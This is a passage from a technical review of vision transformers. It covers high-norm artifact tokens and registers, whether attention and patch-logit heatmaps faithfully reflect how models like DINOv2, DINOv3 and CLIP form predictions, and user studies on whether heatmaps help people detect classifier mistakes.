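| Segmentation without labels (VOC 2012), % | 55.8 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| Depth error, linear probe (lower is better) | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.337 |

SINDER did better than registers on tasks that need a label or depth for every location, but slightly worse on classification. It did better partly because it is trained to make tokens resemble their neighbors. Neighboring patches usually belong to the same object, so this helps with segmentation whether or not it restores what those patches contained. With a more complex depth predictor, SINDER had a higher error than registers (0.249 compared with 0.234).

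*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) combines registers with brief additional training. Its method, PH-Reg, starts with two copies of a trained model. The first copy stays frozen and processes many shifted and mirrored versions of an image. PH-Reg then moves the resulting patch tokens back to their original positions and averages them. Artifacts do not shift with the image, so realignment leaves them in different positions and averaging dilutes them. The second copy has registers and learns to produce the cleaned tokens from a single image, while most of its weights stay fixed.

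Chen and colleagues tested PH-Reg on CLIP ViT-B/16 by using text descriptions to label regions in eight segmentation benchmarks. The average overlap was 41.85 percent, compared with 32.21 percent for the method they started from, which uses CLIP's value vectors. PH-Reg doesn't need a cutoff for high norms, which would miss the artifacts with unusually low norms that they also found.

Shi and colleagues' LaSt-ViT builds the [CLS] vector, the model's summary of the image, at the end of the network by averaging selected patch tokens. For each entry of the vector, it selects the patches whose value changes least when a filter smooths their tokens. Shi and colleagues assume that tokens from the main object are more stable under this filter than background tokens. LaSt-ViT removes high-norm tokens and, unlike registers, makes the patches most similar to [CLS] fall on objects. But it has to be part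 of the model's training, so it doesn't help with existing models.

### Which recent encoders use registers?

DINOv3, released in 2025, uses four registers. *DINOv3* chose them after comparing three remedies, each in a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 150,000 steps: registers, a learned constant key and value in every head (as in Jiang and colleagues' replacement), and a learned constant vector added to the attention output.

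| Remedy | ImageNet accuracy, % | Segmentation (ADE20k), % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 53.2 |
| Four registers | 86.6 | 53.0 |
| Constant key and value | 86.5 | 52.7 |
| Constant added to the output | 86.3 | 52.2 |

Registers removed the high-norm patch tokens but barely changed accuracy and made segmentation slightly worse. The constant key and value left some high-norm patch tokens. Adding a constant to the output removed the clear outliers but raised patch-token norms overall.

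Registers do not remove another kind of outlier found in DINOv3. A few entries of the token vectors are extremely large in every patch of every image, and they grow from layer to layer. They don't produce bright spots in a norm map because they affect all patches alike. They could still distort a map of the similarity between patches, since vectors that share a few huge entries all point in roughly the same direction. The final layer normalization scales these entries down, and the DINOv3 paper recommends applying it before using the last layer's tokens.

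SigLIP 2, a widely used 2025 image-text encoder, has no registers. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found severe high-norm tokens in the encoder's last few layers, with the strongest in the second-to-last. A norm map of only the final output could therefore understate the problem. In one version of SigLIP 2, they found two separate sources of high-norm tokens and had to apply the test-time procedure twice.

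They mainly wanted to generate images from the encoder's patch tokens. Adding test-time registers to the Base version lowered the FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 5.89 to 4.63. Ignoring the high-norm tokens during the generator's training worsened it slightly, to 6.06. This supports the view that the tokens have lost information about their patches, since ignoring them would not recover it.

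*RADIO1D* (2026) reports that three of SigLIP 2's tokens can each be used to classify the whole image well, much like the high-norm tokens in DINOv2. The same paper shows that an encoder's patch tokens can deteriorate after its original training. Its example is C-RADIOv4, an encoder from January 2026 trained to imitate DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and the segmentation model SAM3 (*C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, 2026). The encoder's patch tokens at first resembled those of DINOv3, but after further training inside a multimodal model they became noisy and more like those of SigLIP 2. The norm map of the exact version in use is therefore worth inspecting, even if the original encoder was clean.

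DINOv2 is available with and without registers, so a paper that shows DINOv2 attention maps should name the version. Jiang and colleagues found no public version of OpenCLIP with trained registers.

### Why training produces these tokens

The register neurons explain how a trained model creates high-norm tokens, but not why training produces these neurons. Darcet and colleagues could not isolate the cause, and Baxevanakis and colleagues still call the origin of the high norms an open question.

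The need for an attention sink is the best-supported explanation, since a constant key and value fully restored OpenCLIP's accuracy. But the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model had such constants throughout its training and still developed some high-norm patches, which should not happen if the need for a sink were the only cause. One possible reason is that the constants, unlike a register, cannot change from layer to layer and from image to image. DINO is also hard to explain, because it uses the same softmax but has no high-norm patches.

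Shi and colleagues blame what they call lazy aggregation. Labels and captions describe whole images, most patches show background, and attention can carry information about the object anywhere. A model can then reduce its training error by collecting evidence about the object in background tokens. They tested both parts of this idea by measuring how often the patch most similar to [CLS] lay inside the box around the object:

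- Larger patches reduce the proportion of background tokens. Increasing the patch size of a ViT-Base from 16 to 28 pixels raised the share from 44 to 52 percent, but accuracy fell from 62 to 55 percent.
- Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the share from 50.1 to 59.8 percent, while accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 percent.

Both results fit the hypothesis, although larger patches also make it easier to hit the box by chance. The results are about similarity to [CLS], which can be misplaced even in models without high-norm tokens. They therefore don't show that lazy aggregation causes the high norms.

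Position embeddings may also contribute. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without them had smooth patch tokens, but their own results indicate that position embeddings cannot account for all artifacts. A more direct test would start from DINO's training method and add DINOv2's changes one at a time, including the larger model, the additional data and hidden-patch prediction, until high-norm tokens appeared.

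## Is the prediction built from the patch tokens that a map displays?

Registers remove the false peaks from an attention map, but the clean map explains the model's output only under two assumptions. The [CLS] vector must be roughly a weighted average of the patch tokens, so that the weights show where its content came from, and each patch token must hold evidence about its own part of the image. Both assumptions fail for some widely used models.

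### Patches, registers and the skip connection

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested the patch integration assumption, that [CLS] averages over patches. They split the [CLS] vector by where its content comes from. For one head, and with the output matrix folded into the value vectors, the last attention step of a model with registers gives

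$$z'_{\mathrm{CLS}}=\underbrace{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{patches}}a_jv_j}_{\text{patch part}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}a_jv_j}_{\text{register part}}+a_{\mathrm{CLS}}v_{\mathrm{CLS}}+\underbrace{z_{\mathrm{CLS}}}_{\text{skip part}} .$$

The skip part is the vector that the residual connection carries over from the previous layer. An attention map displays only the weights in the patch part.

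The register and skip parts can also contain information about the image. Registers and [CLS] start from the same vectors for every image, so any image information they contain must have come from patches in earlier layers. The last layer's map doesn't show which patches it came from.

An attention map can misrepresent how much each patch contributes to [CLS], as an invented example shows. In the last layer, [CLS] gives 20 percent of its attention to patches on a dog, 10 percent to patches of grass and 70 percent to a register. The attention map therefore shows the dog getting twice as much attention as the grass. But 10 percent of the register's content came from the dog in earlier layers, and 90 percent came from the grass. If all the value vectors are equally long and nothing cancels, 27 percent of what [CLS] receives comes from the dog and 73 percent from the grass.

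### How much attention goes to registers

Lappe and Giese measured how the last layer's [CLS] token divides its attention in the four published DINOv2 models with registers. On photographs from MS COCO, the Small (21 million parameters) and Base (86 million) models attended mainly to patches, while the Large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion) models attended more strongly to registers. In the giant model, [CLS] attended mainly to patches for some images and almost ignored them for others.

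Other measurements show the same pattern. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) report in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* that registers receive 17.9 percent of the last layer's [CLS] attention in DINOv2 Small and 25.6 percent in DINOv2 Base. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that a single register gets most of this attention in DINOv2 Giant.

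After the usual rescaling, a map looks equally vivid whether the patches received 90 percent of the attention or 5 percent. Anyone publishing an attention map of a model with registers could report the patches' total share of attention beside it.

### What the patch part contributes

A register with a large attention weight may still contribute little if its value vector is short, or if it only repeats what the patches supply. Lappe and Giese therefore set the last attention layer's weights on either all the registers or all the patches to zero, and compared the result with the output of the unchanged layer. They left the skip part out of this comparison.

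Their measure was linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Each row of $X$ is the unchanged output for one image and each row of $Y$ is the altered output for the same image, after subtracting the average row from each matrix. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}} .$$

The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot products between all pairs of images. CKA is therefore close to 1 when the same images are near each other in both outputs, and low when the two arrangements have little in common.

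For the Small and Base models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. The match was much worse in larger models, and in the giant model the registers alone matched the full output better than the patches did. The results were the same on ImageNet photographs.

Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, using one photograph for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then tested it on either the patch part or the register part of the output for one other photograph per class. With the patch part, it did poorly for the Large and giant models, even though an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the top five. This suggests that the class information in the full output does not come mainly from the patch part. The patch tokens may still contain information about the class, but encode it differently from the full output on which the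 classifier was trained.

For one photograph, the giant model's attention map looks clean, but the patch part has a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output. This can happen in two ways. If $p$ is the patch part and $r$ is the rest, then

$$\cos(p,\,p+r)=\frac{\lVert p\rVert^2+p\cdot r}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert p+r\rVert}.$$

When $p$ and $r$ are at right angles, this equals the length of the patch part divided by the length of the whole, so a value this close to zero would require the patch part to be about a hundredth of the total or less. Alternatively, $r$ may contain a component that cancels $p$. The patches would then still matter, because that component would reappear without them, but the map would not show this. Lappe and Giese note that not every image shows such a large mismatch.

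### The same problem without registers

A model without registers can bypass the last layer's patch tokens through the skip connection. Lappe and Giese compared the lengths of the patch part and the skip part in the original DINOv2 models. Both were substantial in the three smaller models, but the skip part was much longer in the giant model.

They also compared the [CLS] vector after each layer with the final one. In the three smaller models, the similarity jumped at the last layer, which suggests that the last round of attention contributes much of the final vector. In the giant model, the similarity rose smoothly, and the vector was already very close to its final state one layer earlier. The usual attention map for this model therefore shows which patches contributed to a small final correction.

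Lappe and Giese hypothesize that the largest models have more capacity than their training task needs, and so finish the summary of the image early. But the models differ in training as well as size, because the developers of DINOv2 distilled the smaller ones from the giant one. The experiments also don't cover CLIP or models trained on labels.

Class-specific methods that use only the last layer have the same gap. A gradient can correctly show how a patch token in that layer affects the class score, but the map will omit evidence that reached [CLS] in earlier layers. Chefer and colleagues got most of their improvement on a ViT-B by reweighting the last block alone, which may not work as well on a model like the giant DINOv2.

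Methods that cover all the layers can follow evidence through registers and the skip connection. Rollout and GAE do this if the software keeps the registers' rows and columns in every matrix and drops them only at the end. Both still give the skip connection a fixed weight, which is a poor approximation when the skip connection's contribution dominates. Relevance propagation back to the pixels divides the credit according to each part's actual contribution, so these findings are less of a problem for it. The deletion test can also detect a patch's effect regardless of how its information reached [CLS].

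### Registers that look the same for every image

Darcet and colleagues could classify images from a single high-norm token. However, Wang and colleagues (SINDER) inferred that these tokens contain almost no information about the image, because their direction is nearly constant.

Lappe and Giese found the same apparent contradiction in the registers of the giant model. Just before the last layer, the register with the highest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 across images. A few very large entries account for nearly all of the vector's length, so they almost entirely determine the cosine. Layer normalization shrinks these entries before the model computes keys and values.

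Suppose a register with three entries is (500, 12, 5) for one image and (500, −5, 12) for another. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.9993. Layer normalization multiplies each entry by its own learned scale. If the scales are 0.01, 1 and 1, the vectors become (5, 12, 5) and (5, −5, 12), and their similarity drops to 0.13. (This example omits the centering step. Dividing by the standard deviation would not change the angle.) A linear probe can also give the large entry a small weight, which is why Darcet and colleagues' classifiers worked.

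Both measurements were therefore correct, and a token with high cosine similarity can still contain image information. This does not show whether the model needs that information.

### Replacing the registers' content

Parodi and colleagues tested whether the model needs the content of its registers. After every layer, they replaced the registers with zeros, the average register over 5,000 images, random noise with the same mean and variance, or registers from other images. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier then recognized ImageNet classes from the [CLS] vector.

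| Registers | DINOv2 Small | DINOv3 Small | DINOv2 Base | DINOv3 Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 | 55.2 | 36.8 |
| Average | 67.0 | 62.1 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 62.0 | 74.3 | 73.4 |
| From other images | 67.8 | 62.0 | 74.7 | 73.4 |

Zeros greatly reduce performance, but they are unlike anything the later layers received during training. The deletion test has the same problem when it replaces a patch with black pixels. The other three replacements have little effect, even though they remove everything specific to the image. Scores for matching parts of objects between images and for labeling regions also changed by about one point or less.

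Lappe and Giese found that Small and Base models rely mainly on patches, so the larger models are a better test. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports the same result for these larger models. When every register was fixed at its average over 10,000 images, accuracy fell from 86.3 to 86.2 percent for the Large model and stayed at 87.0 percent for the giant one.

This seems to conflict with the finding that registers dominate the giant model's last attention step. The register part must vary between images, because CKA subtracts the average and a constant part would not match anything. The results can be reconciled in at least two ways. First, the accuracy test includes the skip part, which may already contain the class by the last layer. Second, a register with fixed content can still pass on information through its attention weight, because the [CLS] query determines how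 much of the register each head adds. With four registers and 24 heads, the model has 96 such weights to vary. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations.

Either way, the model can recognize ImageNet classes without passing image content through its registers, as in the example of the dog and the grass. The skip connection is therefore the main remaining reason to distrust the giant model's map. The tests cover a few standard tasks on frozen features, and the registers' content may matter more for other tasks.

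### Should developers leave registers out?

Lappe and Giese recommend that developers build future general-purpose encoders without registers and without a [CLS] token in the hidden layers. To keep global information out of the patch tokens, they suggest a penalty like SINDER's, which makes defective tokens resemble their neighbors.

Removing only the registers would not be enough, since the skip part dominated in a giant model without registers. SINDER doesn't solve this either, because it repairs an existing DINOv2 and keeps its [CLS] token. A model that forms its summary at the end by averaging patch tokens would build its prediction from those tokens, and Shi and colleagues designed LaSt-ViT roughly this way. But its patch tokens still pass through many layers of attention, so they may contain information from elsewhere in the image.

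It is also unknown whether following the advice reduces accuracy. Lappe and Giese say that someone still has to compare models of equal complexity with and without the restriction.

Other researchers are making more use of registers. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) reports that they contain useful information beyond that in [CLS]. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange information between input images and keeps them for later tasks. For someone who only wants a trustworthy heatmap, using an explanation method that covers all the layers is probably easier than giving up registers. Giving up registers makes more sense when the model's last attention map has to serve as the explanation.

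### Reading a class from every patch token

The map would be misleading if patch tokens did not describe their own patches, even if [CLS] were an exact average of those tokens. A popular way to inspect a patch token is to treat it as the final [CLS] token, applying the model's last normalization and classifier to it and reading off the logit for a class such as "elephant". For CLIP, the user instead compares the token with the text "a photo of an elephant". Doing this for every patch gives a heatmap without gradients.

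The technique comes from language models, where it is called the logit lens. A language model's output matrix is trained to turn every token into a prediction. In a standard ViT, the classifier is trained only on [CLS], so training does not ensure that its outputs for patch tokens are meaningful.

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this on the photographs in PartImageNet++, which come with object outlines. They usually took the patch tokens that enter the last layer. For each photograph, they averaged the correct class's score separately over the object's patches and the background's patches. The last column of the table gives the share of photographs in which the object's average was higher.

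| Model | Accuracy, % | Object scored above background, % |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6 | 92.2 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6 | 1.4 |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 92.4 | 6.4 |
| DINOv2-L | 92.6 | 63.5 |
| DINOv2-L with registers | 93.2 | 41.1 |
| DINOv2-g | 93.1 | 75.6 |
| DINOv2-g with registers | 93.5 | 96.8 |
| CLIP-B/16 | not reported | 2.0 |
| CLIP-L/14 | not reported | 4.3 |

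(Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which small changes do not raise the error much.)

Schaffer and colleagues call a model's maps aligned when the object usually scores higher than the background, and inverted when the background usually scores higher. Classifiers with inverted maps recognize the photographs about as well as those with aligned maps. DeiT-S and DeiT-B share a design and a training recipe, yet their maps are nearly opposite. Registers made the object score higher less often in DINOv2-L and more often in DINOv2-g, so they do not explain the difference.

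Several checks make a technical error unlikely. Many of DeiT-S's scores are negative, so longer vectors on the object could have lowered the object's scores even if their direction was no different. But with cosine similarity, which ignores length, the object scored higher in only 1.3 percent of photographs. With the patch tokens that leave the last layer, the object scored higher in 93.8 percent of photographs for ViT-B/16, 2.2 percent for DeiT-S and 14.3 percent for CLIP-B/16.

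All the models trained on image-text pairs produced inverted maps. Schaffer and colleagues suspected that the cause was CLIP's training objective, which uses a softmax to compare each image with every caption in a batch. But when they trained a model with the SigLIP objective, which scores each image-caption pair separately, its maps were also inverted, with a share of 22.5 percent. Scale did not correct the inversion either, since the share in 29 OpenCLIP models ranged from 2.0 to 13.8 percent and tended to fall with more training data.

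### Small models on artificial images

To find out what determines the direction, Schaffer and colleagues trained hundreds of small vision transformers on artificial images. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 by 8 object at a random position. They changed how much the object's pixels varied relative to the background's.

The 198 classifiers tended to produce aligned maps when the background varied much more than the object, and inverted maps when the object varied much more. When the two varied about equally, the maps usually showed no clear difference. The 232 models trained on pairs, as CLIP is, instead tended to produce inverted maps at both extremes and aligned maps when object and background varied about equally.

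These were only tendencies. In one setup, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced an aligned, an inverted and an uninformative map. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, so failed training doesn't explain the differences. The experiments show that neither the architecture nor the training objective determines the map's direction, but they are too simple to be used to predict that direction for a model trained on photographs.

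### One optimal classifier with opposite maps

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that a transformer can be optimal and still have inverted maps. In their proof, an image is a row of $N$ numbers. One random position holds an object, whose value $z_n$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for class $i$. All other positions hold background noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.

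The evidence for class $i$ at position $n$ is

$$e_{i,n}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{p_i(z_n)}{p_0(z_n)},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability density for an object of class $i$ and $p_0$ is the density for the background. Up to a constant factor, this is how much more likely the value is under class $i$ than under the background. The object could be anywhere, so the best possible classifier adds up the evidence over all positions. Its logit for class $i$ is $\log v_i+\beta_i$, where $v_i=\sum_n e_{i,n}$ and $\beta_i$ depends only on the class.

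A transformer with one layer and one head can compute this exactly. Each patch token contains its evidence for every class, and [CLS] starts with zeros in those entries. Attention is uniform, so each of the $N+1$ tokens gets a weight of $1/(N+1)$. The value matrix multiplies every token by $(N+1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a number that the designer can choose. After the residual connection, the entries for class $i$ are

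$$\text{[CLS]: } \alpha v_i, \qquad\qquad \text{patch } n\text{: } e_{i,n}+\alpha v_i .$$

The classifier divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. For [CLS] this gives $\log v_i+\beta_i$, the optimal logit, whatever $\alpha$ is. For a patch it gives

$$\log\!\left(v_i+\frac{e_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right)+\beta_i .$$

More evidence raises a patch's score when $\alpha$ is positive and lowers it when $\alpha$ is negative. Suppose $\beta_i$ is zero and the evidence is 6 at the object and 1 at each of two background positions, so $v_i=8$.

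| $\alpha$ | [CLS] logit | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.20 |
| −1 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 2.08 |

The predictions are identical in all three cases, so the training error provides no basis for choosing among them. By the theorem, on average over images of a class, the object scores higher for every $\alpha>0$ and lower for every $\alpha\le-1$. As $\alpha$ grows in either direction, the difference disappears in every image. The only condition is that the class differs from the background.

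The proof compares one object value with one background value. Let $L(z)$ be the likelihood ratio of object to background at $z$, and let $D(x,y)$ be the difference between the scores of two patches with values $x$ and $y$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign of $D$. This makes it possible to write the expected difference between object and background as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L(x)-L(y))\,D(x,y)\big],$$

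where $x$ and $y$ both come from the background distribution. $D$ has the same sign as $\alpha(L(x)-L(y))$, so the product has the sign of $\alpha$ for every pair with different ratios.

The toy model has uniform attention and a single layer, and its token vectors need at least one more entry than there are classes. ViT-B does not meet this last condition on ImageNet, since it has 768 entries for 1,000 classes. The logarithm in the classifier is also unusual, but without it the model makes the same decisions and its maps can still be aligned, inverted or uninformative. The proof shows that a model with inverted maps can perform perfectly, but it does not explain why DeiT-S is inverted and DeiT-B is not.

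### Which heatmaps inherit the inversion?

Schaffer and colleagues leave gradient-based maps for later work, but the toy model is simple enough to calculate some of them. Its attention map is flat for every $\alpha$, so it says nothing about the object, and the inversion doesn't affect it. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, as GAE does, gives

$$\frac{1}{N+1}\cdot\frac{(N+1)\,\alpha\, e_{i,n}}{\alpha v_i}=\frac{e_{i,n}}{v_i},$$

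which is 0.75 for the object and 0.125 for each background patch. The factor $\alpha$ cancels, so the map is right in all three cases. The proportional rule of relevance propagation gives the same shares. Methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs, such as RISE, cannot depend on $\alpha$ at all.

This is because these methods account for what the last layer does to a patch token before it reaches the classifier. In a real ViT, the value and output matrices transform the token before [CLS] receives it. If those matrices reverse the "elephant" direction, a token that points away from "elephant" adds evidence for "elephant". Applying the classifier directly to the token skips this transformation.

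One version of Grad-CAM has the same problem. It takes the patch tokens from the output of the last block and weights their channels by the gradient at [CLS]. If the classifier is linear and we leave out the final normalization, that gradient is the vector of class weights, so the map is the patch-by-patch class score without its constant term. In the toy model with $\alpha=-1$, the map assigns 0.25 to the object and 0.875 to each background patch. On DeiT-S, this version would probably highlight the background in most photographs. Grad-CAM computed at the normalized input to the last block doesn't have this particular fault, because its gradients pass through the value and output matrices.

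An inverted class map also doesn't prove that evidence about the object has moved into the background tokens. In the toy model, every patch token keeps its own evidence, but the classifier reads it with the wrong sign. Shi and colleagues argue that evidence does move this way in real models, citing the similarity between patch tokens and the [CLS] vector. In their ViT-B/16, most of the patches with the highest similarity were in the background, while the ViT-B/16 of Schaffer and colleagues was almost always aligned. These results don't contradict each other, because the two groups used different trained models and different scores.

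Shi and colleagues also ran a kind of deletion test on their similarity map, masking patches in the photographs and then classifying the masked photographs. Masking the most similar patches, up to 70 percent of the image, did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it, by 1.2 percentage points in one case. Masking the same share of the least similar patches lowered accuracy by up to 60 points. For this model, the similarity map ranked the patches almost in reverse order of their importance.

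Reversing the colors would improve that map, but it isn't a reliable fix in general. Schaffer and colleagues found that in the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L, maps were inverted for photographs of animals and had no clear direction for other objects. In the last layer, maps had no clear direction for animals and were aligned for other objects.

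## Do heatmaps help people find a model's mistakes?

People can draw the wrong conclusion about a model from a heatmap, even if the heatmap is faithful. Researchers can test whether heatmaps help by giving people a task with a known answer, with and without the heatmap. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2021 and 2022, and all of them used convolutional networks.

### Predicting what the model will answer

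In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and asked them to predict a classifier's output. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Most groups also saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because participants could have used a map to guess the answer without having learned anything about the model. One control group saw no maps, and another saw maps of generally eye-catching regions, computed without the classifier.

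The first classifier told wolves from huskies by the background. It was wrong on half of the images, so recognizing the animals did not help people predict its answers. The second separated two plant families by their leaves, a task that is hard for people without training. The third was a standard ResNet-50, which often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the percentage of the classifiers' answers that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

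| Shown while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map computed without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points on the wolves and huskies, but no method helped significantly on the foxes. Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a heatmap shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A map that highlights snow suggests a simple rule, while one that highlights a fox's ears leaves open whether the model responds to their size, shape or color. Heatmaps also helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports this explanation. Scores on the deletion test did not predict which maps would help people.

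### Judging whether a prediction is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 people without special training to decide whether a ResNet-34 had labeled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the predicted label and the model's confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the regions that best preserve the class score. For comparison, one group saw a separate network's map of the most prominent object, made without access to the classifier, and another saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class.

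The table gives the percentage of correct judgments. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and the rest were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier.

| Shown besides the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
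| Most prominent object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to accuracy on ImageNet, and extremal perturbation significantly lowered accuracy on the dog images. In a separate test with 11 machine learning researchers, those who used Grad-CAM were 68.00 percent accurate and those who saw similar photographs were 76.67 percent accurate, but the gap is uncertain because so few people took part.

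Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest to match their usual frequencies in ImageNet. The best heatmap group then reached 88.77 percent, compared with 84.79 percent for confidence alone. But the map of the most prominent object also helped, so at least some of the gain did not depend on showing how the classifier works. People may have looked at the object more carefully. With dog breeds, the heatmap groups did worse than a rule that accepts every prediction above a fixed confidence level.

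*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, they believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent. No group did this task without an explanation, so the results don't show how much of the misplaced trust came from the maps.

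In another task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species, with the species names hidden, and picked the one they thought was correct. They were right 71.2 percent of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4 percent of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The maps helped people identify the species only when the model had predicted it correctly.

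A heatmap that highlights the object can lead people to accept a wrong prediction. A model that mistakes one bird for another usually still relies on the bird, so the map looks sensible whether or not the prediction is right. Similar training photographs can reveal the mistake because they show what the predicted class looks like. In one example, a classifier labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the bird, while the training photographs showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Comparing photographs works less well when the classes look nearly the same to an untrained person, as many dog breeds do.

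### Noticing a false cue

Heatmaps should be better suited to finding a false cue, because the cue may lie away from the object. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models they had trained to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue only if it switched more than 85 percent of the images it had assigned to other classes to the cue's class when the cue was added.

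The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For models that relied on a false cue, the median answer was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not the researchers had warned people about false cues. SmoothGrad made people more cautious, but the typical participant still did not reject the faulty model. The median fell to 2 only when people had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names.

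Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On dog photographs with a tag, gradient maps had a structural similarity to the ideal map of 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. Much of this similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps. Still, a highlighted tag is poor evidence that the model uses it, because a tag has sharp edges and gradient maps can trace edges even in untrained networks. *Feature salience* (2026), which used watermarks and changes in lightness, likewise concludes that explanations reflect how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

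The opposite error occurs when the cue is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier trained on photographs in which a red patch indicated the class "sheep". The model mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not reveal the reason, because the photograph contained no patch to highlight. Tracing the prediction back to the most influential training images and marking the pixels responsible did reveal the patch.

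Some cues in an image have no clear location. All the heatmap methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested struggled with the blurred background. Even a map that correctly highlights the background doesn't show whether the model uses the blur or the grass. A cue that covers the whole image, such as a slight change in brightness, is even harder to identify from a heatmap. If a tag inside one patch of a ViT-B/16 adds 2 to a logit, that patch will probably stand out. But if a change in brightness adds the same 2 spread evenly over 196 patches, each patch receives about 0.01, and a dog's ear that adds 0.1 looks ten times as important.

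Heatmaps work best when the viewer already suspects that the model relies on a visible, localized cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain the cue, for the class that the cue indicates. Because heatmaps can suggest that a model relies on a cue when it doesn't, it also helps to make the same map for a model known to ignore the cue, if one is available. Removing the cue and checking whether the prediction changes is safer still.

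*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may reveal cues that nobody suspected. It offers a way to score the methods, but a good score doesn't show that a person would notice the cue. Looking at many images together may also help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up heatmap scores within labeled regions, such as "sky" or "road", across a dataset. These tables revealed false cues that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, detailed heatmaps helped researchers find and remove hidden biases in images of tissue.

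All of this assumes an honest developer, since it is possible to train a model so that its heatmaps mislead.

### Doctors and radiographers

Recent medical experiments mostly find that a heatmap adds little to the model's answer. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 94 radiographers and students examined X-rays of arms and hands. The classifier, a convolutional ResNet-152, was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants judged each image first without AI feedback, then with a Grad-CAM map, and finally with the model's diagnosis and confidence.

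Average accuracy was 52.2 percent without help, 52.8 percent with the heatmap and 60.6 percent with the model's diagnosis. On examinations that showed an injury or disease, the heatmap lowered accuracy from 62.7 to 58.5 percent. (The paper's text gives a larger drop, from 65.85 to 57.62 percent, and reports it as statistically significant.) Accuracy also fell when the model was wrong, from 62.3 to 58.8 percent, so the heatmap did not help people catch the model's mistakes. One weakness of the design is that people saw the heatmap before the model's diagnosis, so they could not tell whether a bright area was meant as evidence of a fracture or of a healthy bone.

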